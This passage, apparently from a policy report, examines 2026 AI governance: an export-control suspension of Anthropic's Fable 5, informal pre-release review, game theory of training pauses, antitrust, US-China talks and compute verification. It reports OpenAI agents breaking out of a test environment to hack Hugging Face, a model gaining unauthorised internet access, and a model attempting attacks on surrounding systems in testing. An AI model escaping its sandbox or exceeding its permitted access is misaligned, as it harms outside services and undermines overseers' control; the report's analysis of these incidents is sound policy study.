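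The letter applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the model's weights could therefore bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. It could also slow the training of later models, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers.

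### Whether using a model means exporting it

A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on a server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

Most commentators doubted that this counts as an export. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls the government's probable reading "a considerable stretch". Mayer Brown notes that the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed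 a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked this power.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo. If he was right, Anthropic switched off more than the law required. But Anthropic risked criminal penalties and had less than ninety minutes to decide, so it had good reason to read the letter broadly.

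The government's best reply, which Rozenshtein sets out, is that the model's answers count as technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. If Fable 5 gave a user abroad instructions for building one, that information would leave the country even though the weights did not. But most of the model's answers contain no such information. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Another objection, in the Harvard essay, is that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without saying which controlled items their answers would help someone build.

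Officials could also point to distillation, which needs only a model's answers and which Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of using. The Harvard essay responds that an expert can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The possibility of distillation is therefore a weak reason to treat every use of a model as a release.

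Still, the government would have had a large advantage in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A challenger couldn't have won just by showing that Lutnick gave poor reasons, the way the drilling companies won in 2010. It would probably have had to show that he exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The government's case looks weaker now, because the rule concerns certain countries and the ban was worldwide.

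### Who resisted

Anthropic had the most to lose, but it didn't sue over the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company disagreed with the order but would comply, and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Anthropic had practical reasons to negotiate, since it had recently filed for a stock-market listing and was already fighting the Department of War in court.

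Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued instead. The American company employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington. It claimed that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, Business Standard reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

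Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. The company then dropped its claims, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge had decided whether using a model is an export, so the government could argue again that it is. Courts sometimes hear a challenge to an order that has ended, if such orders are too short to litigate and the plaintiff is likely to face another. But Legion had regained access to the model and had little reason to pay for a longer case.

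A group of security experts also objected, arguing in an open letter on 14 June that the ban took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems, while other models could still find similar flaws. The National Security Agency was among the users affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for a British exemption, and President Trump refused.

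On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which are published in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, what criteria he would use to lift the order, and whether he would apply the same standard to other developers. We can't tell how much any of these complaints influenced the outcome. The administration also had its own reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

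### What Anthropic agreed to

Neither side has published a written agreement. When Lutnick withdrew the order, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic's own account of the terms is therefore the fullest.

Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 that it says blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company then made four broader commitments:

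- *Early access.* When a new model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated agencies can test it and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- *Information.* Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and show them its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- *Joint research.* It will provide dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for work on shared priorities.
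- *A common standard.* It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary rules for security and testing.

Anthropic would probably have made some of these commitments anyway. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it says the commitments partly reflect that work.

It is unclear whether the suspension achieved its purpose. Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, so by its account there was little danger to remove. If the government was right about the danger, the new filter addressed one weakness, but Anthropic expects people to find others. Lutnick imposed the order "until further notice" and named no condition for ending it, so outsiders can't tell whether he lifted it because the danger had passed or because the order had become too burdensome.

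### The informal review that followed

When Lutnick lifted the order, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute requires developers to get such approval. OpenAI had already accepted a similar review. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said this shouldn't become the long-term practice. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

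The President's executive order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give officials a model up to 30 days before its release. According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, the White House announced on 3 August that the scheme was ready but didn't publish the rules or name the companies taking part.

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the records. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the nonprofit called the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, filed a declaration in support. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, a White House spokesperson says the government doesn't have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified.

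The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, citing national security among other grounds, but it had to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The index lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages sent to AI laboratories between 25 June and 17 September. The messages name "trusted partners" whom officials had cleared to use a model before its release.

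These dates show that officials were approving individual customers five weeks before the framework was finished. The government cites only one record on its legal authority, a draft executive order from May, and it has withheld that too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

### What the case means for the four views

Securitisation theory only partly explains the start of the suspension. Lutnick wrote a private letter under an existing statute, without persuading Congress or the public that the country faced a grave threat, and Sacks defended the decision publicly afterwards. Bigo's version fits better, because he expects officials to make something a security matter through routine work such as licensing. The case also supports the earlier suggestion that a government worried about foreign rivals might restrict a single dangerous model even if it would never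 accept a general pause.

The reversal view correctly predicts that a restriction costly to a rich American company will end soon. Its usual explanation, that the public gets bored, doesn't apply here because eighteen days is too short for that. The restriction ended because Anthropic offered changes that officials were willing to accept, and both sides wanted a settlement.

The entrenchment view fits what happened afterwards, since the restriction ended while officials went on deciding who could use new models first. But the President had ordered the voluntary scheme ten days before Lutnick's letter, so the suspension did not create it. The suspension probably gave developers a stronger reason to cooperate. The review was only a few months old in November, so it is too soon to say that it has become permanent.

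The coalition view explains why nobody fought to keep the suspension. Anthropic's rivals might have gained customers, but they had reason to fear receiving a similar letter. The review could attract more support because trusted partners can use powerful models before their competitors, and they would lose that advantage if the review ended. There is no sign yet that they are lobbying to keep it.

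A training pause would be a much harder test than this suspension. Anthropic could keep training, its customers could switch to its older models, and its engineers could meet the government's immediate demand with a new filter in about two weeks. A developer under a six-month pause would have no such quick remedy and therefore much more reason to go to court. Export controls would also give the government little power over training inside the United States.

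## Whether a pause survives competition between companies and states

A developer that stops training gives its rivals time to catch up, so it may refuse to pause alone even if it wants everyone to pause. Governments face the same problem. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 without any agreement, but it needed only a few weeks each time to fix particular faults. A pause long enough to find out whether the next generation of models is safe would give rivals much more time to catch up, and neither the leading companies nor the United States and China have agreed to one.

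### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. Each gets a payoff of R if both pause and P if both race. If only one pauses, it gets S and the other gets T. A payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including profits and the chance of a catastrophe. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

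| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | R = 8 | S = 0 |
| Developer races | T = 6 | P = 3 |

If the rival pauses, the developer gains R − T = 2 by pausing too. If the rival races, the developer loses P − S = 3 by pausing. Let q be the chance that the rival pauses. As long as R exceeds T and P exceeds S, pausing has the higher expected payoff when q exceeds (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)), which here is 0.6. A developer that is 70 percent sure that its rival will pause should pause, and one that is 50 percent sure should race, even though both developers would be better off if both paused. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who would slow down if others did, seem to see themselves in roughly this position.

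Suppose a lone racer could capture most of the market, so that T is 9. Racing then has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, 9 against 8 if the rival pauses and 3 against 0 if the rival races. No value of q makes pausing the better choice, so trust no longer helps and somebody has to change the payoffs. For example, if inspectors catch half of all lone racers and impose a penalty worth 6, the expected value of T falls to 6 and the threshold for q is 0.6 again.

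Much of the argument about pausing is about whether a developer gains more by continuing while others pause (T) than by pausing along with them (R). People who think an uncontrolled model would harm its own developer along with everyone else will estimate a low T, while those who expect the winner to dominate the economy will estimate a high one.

A pause becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of pausing, and the pause fails if any one of them races. The chance that all five pause is 59 percent, just short of the threshold.

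### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until the company had more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. That run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

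OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about hacking. By 1 September OpenAI considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. The company resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, the news agency ANI reported.

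News reports give two dates for the September incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, gives 2 September. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives 20 September, based on a report that OpenAI updated on 25 September. The later date is almost certainly right because it is 11 days before 1 October, and the syndicated story probably dropped the zero from "20".

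Anthropic's pauses were also partial. It disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Under a 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling it. It removed that commitment in February 2026, after about two and a half years. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense in the two-developer game, where a developer that pauses alone does worst. But when two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so each can cite the other as its reason to continue.

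### Repairing a fault and proving that a model is safe

OpenAI could end its September pause quickly because it had a specific problem to repair. It used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. Although engineers can test whether a repair works, they can't easily show that no other weakness exists. According to Exame, OpenAI expects that future models might find more.

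Tests of a model's behaviour have a similar limit. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of cases when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even with a perfect score on 300 such tests, a model's true failure rate could still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, it would fail about ten thousand times in a million similar tasks.

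A company that pauses until it has proved a model safe might therefore wait for years while pressure from its rivals grows. In August, OpenAI set a weaker condition, requiring more evidence of alignment before it restarted its largest run. It restarted the run ten days after announcing the condition, and its statement didn't specify how much evidence had been enough. Nothing in the statement suggests that fear of a rival cut the pause short, but a pause of a few weeks is too short to show whether a company could withstand competition for a year.

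Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's own account for much of this. The company announced the October resumption on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, two groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

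Some of the burden continued after the pauses ended. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. A competitor that skips the monitoring saves that computing, so competition could weaken these safeguards even if it never ends a pause early.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, but not to stop. He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors and that the July attack had shown what a more capable system might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two", if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

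Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators could raise q in the game. An evaluator inside OpenAI would probably have known on 1 October that training had resumed. Rivals who could rely on prompt reports from evaluators would have less reason to fear secret racing, but each company would have to let its evaluators share what they saw.

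Other executives responded warmly but promised little. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would keep dangerous products off the market but would not slow the race to train them. It would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during internal testing.

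Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product, according to *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, from the French technology site Clubic. His argument applies better to harm to customers than to harm to outsiders, since Hugging Face could suffer the attack without being a customer of OpenAI.

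*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. It defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful developer sets a good example and others copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can set this example, and that this encourages others to race too. He also thinks a company could set a good example from second place.

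### Whether companies may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890, the basis of American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. Antitrust law therefore discourages a joint pause that might suit all developers. It leaves each company free to pause on its own, but the game makes that unattractive.

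Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

The administration was unsympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could shut out newcomers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for a cartel. Some lawmakers also worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according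 to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more open to cooperation on safety. He thought existing law left enough room for it and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he pointed to a 2014 cybersecurity policy under which companies can share technical information about threats. But that policy doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, since warning a rival about a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing with that rival to train more slowly.

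Specialists differ on how a court would treat a slowdown. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented joint safety protocols as the purpose and slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Antitrust Division, thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. A common standard could also become a ceiling. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

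Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by ordering the pause, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. If Congress doesn't act, the Justice Department can tell companies whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one already filed against four developers.

### What the United States and China have agreed

A pause confined to American companies would leave China free to continue. The first official talks between the two governments on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees an American proposal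 to limit a capability as "a trap". Later in 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the US-China contacts in 2026. After a summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also planned a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance but wanted the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

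Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the US-China AI dialogue had been established. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

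The agreements announced by the US and China do not limit training. An incident channel might help if both governments wanted to stop at the same time, because each would learn of the danger quickly. But Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

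*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations", but not if they destroy trillions of dollars of value. It also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI. In the game, the second remark implies a very high T. It also puts the nation's position before any danger to humanity, which was the obstacle Sears identified.

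### Checking whether a rival has stopped

Governments could verify a compute limit more easily for very large training runs than for smaller ones. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that speed, a developer needs about 29,000 of them to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites or from the company that supplies its power. A run of 10^25 operations in the same time would take a tenth as many chips and could fit in an unremarkable commercial building.

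Even after finding the building, inspectors would need to know what its chips were running. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Developers would keep records of how they trained the model, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with those records.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered H100s and 29,000 of them are secretly training a forbidden model. If inspectors examined 100 chips at random, and a snapshot from each showed what it had been doing, they would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 29,000.

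Unregistered chips are the weak point. Sales records from American companies would help to build a register, but Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is developing its own chips and has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so inspectors working only in China would miss some of their training. Both governments would also have to let foreign inspectors into data centers that may hold trade secrets or be used for military work. Nuclear-test moratoria were easier to check because seismographs can detect most underground explosions from abroad.

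With enough cooperation, the two countries could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs at declared sites. They couldn't have that system working within a week of an accident, because somebody would first have to build the register and install the snapshot software on the chips. If a pause began suddenly, checking compliance would at first depend on satellite images, spies and the chance that an employee would report a violation.

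### What a lead is worth

The case against pausing unilaterally is that a less careful developer may take the lead. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, it doubles every six months, so a rival whose largest training run used half the leader's compute could match the leader by the end of a six-month pause. Bessent describes Chinese models as dangerous and says that the best protection against them is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

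However, a developer or country that is far enough ahead can pause for a while and still be ahead when it resumes. Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with tighter limits on chip exports to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In the game, a secure lead raises S, the payoff for pausing alone. Raising S alone from 0 to 2 lowers the threshold for q from 0.6 to one third. If S exceeds P, pausing is the better choice even when the rival is certain to race. A rival that learns mostly by copying the leader would also slow down during a pause, because it would have nothing new to copy.

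Alberto and McGuire disagree about how much room the United States has to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. The length of the pause matters as much as the length of the lead, since a six-month lead would be too short to cover the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

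Measures that protect the lead may also make China less willing to join a pause. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had already described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. If chip controls lowered the threshold from 0.6 to one third but also cut the chance that China pauses from 50 percent to 20 percent, the United States would still do better by racing, and a joint pause would be less likely.

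## AI rules that were repealed, delayed or weakened

An emergency halt would face the same lobbyists and elections as ordinary AI rules, most of which restrict developers much less. Between 2023 and 2026 American presidents revoked, dropped or loosened several of these rules, and the European Union postponed others. New governments and organised companies brought about most of the reversals. Officials rarely claimed that AI had proved less dangerous than they had thought.

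### Biden's reporting order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

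Biden's AI order placed little burden on developers, since few models, if any, had crossed its main threshold by the time he left office. President Trump revoked it anyway on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, so the change of government is enough to explain the revocation.

The reporting duty ended immediately because it was based only on the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation that would have made developers report every quarter, but never finalized it.

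Compulsory reporting ended at the federal level, but some of the order's other effects survived. Days after Biden signed it, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the department announced voluntary agreements for the center to test frontier models before release. California also adopted the 10^26 threshold in a 2025 law on frontier models.

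### A chip rule that officials never enforced

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it also covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to wartime rationing. Close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing. Dozens of countries between these groups, including India, Israel and Poland, got national quotas.

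Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had attacked the rule from the start. The new government, the industry and foreign governments all opposed the rule, so we can't tell whose opposition mattered most.

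An agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, but it can stop enforcing one with a press release. The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, until the department formally rescinded it in November 2026 (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The rescission says the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

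The department had nothing ready to replace it. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies in the meantime couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, where data centers grew quickly.

### Selling chips to China, and then tightening again

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the restrictions remained in place after the change of president in 2025. But in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration weakened them by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

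The public learned the scale of the approvals almost a year later, when a House committee chairman released licensing records on 19 November 2026. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to the summary of the records in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all of the chips matched Nvidia's H100, they could perform about thirty training runs of 10^26 operations at once, each lasting 100 days. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The administration had formally given up much of the control, but China received far fewer chips than the licences allowed.

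China has also won a delay by bargaining. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. After trade talks with China, it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). The rule had been in force for about six weeks.

Policy tightened again in November 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule against the rental loophole. Exporters would need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed for 100 days, that many chips could perform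 about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. The Diffusion Rule had let exporters ship more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

The June suspension of Anthropic's models left open whether remote use counts as an export, and the new rule raises that question again. The Commerce Department had asked Congress for a law to cover rented computing power, but Congress has not passed one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the authority for every part of the rule. The law firm also points to a split inside the government, because the department's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release.

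Members of both parties want to make this harder to reverse. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from the House leaders of both parties. One proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China. If it became law, the next chip company that persuaded a president to allow such sales would also need the approval of Congress.

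### The White House order that changed by sixty days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at hacking that the company would not release it widely. The White House then drafted an executive order on frontier models, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May with technology executives present. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony.

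According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks phoned the President to pass on concerns from parts of the industry that a voluntary review of new models might turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and help China take the lead. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI was said to favour the plan, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were said to have reservations.

Trump signed an order on 2 June without a ceremony. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. The cancelled draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, contains the same clause word for word, so the clause does not appear to be a new concession to the critics.

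The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), differs from the draft in only one important way. Under the draft, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the signed order reduced this to 30 days. The signed order also lists the Commerce Secretary among the officials to be consulted, while the draft listed only the head of the department's standards institute.

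The shorter window gives reviewers less time for each model but fewer models to examine at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials using the full window would be reviewing about six models at any time under a 90-day limit and about two under a 30-day limit.

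The industry's objections delayed the order by twelve days and cut the review window by two-thirds, but the scheme survived. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) concludes that the core of the draft remained. Trump had political reasons to go ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order, and the conservative activist Steve Bannon and more than sixty allies had asked for mandatory testing, which went well beyond the draft.

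The administration has continued to prefer voluntary measures. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay itself, partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies needed in order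 to comply.

The delay became law in late July 2026, less than a week before the duties would have started. Most high-risk duties now begin in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices begin in August 2028, a year later than planned. The late standards partly explain the delay, but European leaders had also come to see regulation as a reason their companies were falling behind American ones.

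The companies had also wanted to pause the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties, including the extra ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, had applied since August 2025 and stayed in force. Only a few developers have to meet them, and most of the large ones had already signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals and employers across Europe, which gave many more companies a reason to lobby against them.

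### Attempts to override the states

American states have passed AI laws that Congress hasn't matched, and companies have asked the federal government to override those laws. This kind of override, called preemption, would let an industry defeat many state rules at once.

In May 2025 the House voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how supporters in the Senate tried to save the proposal by renaming it a "temporary pause", shortening it to five years, adding exceptions, and tying it to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

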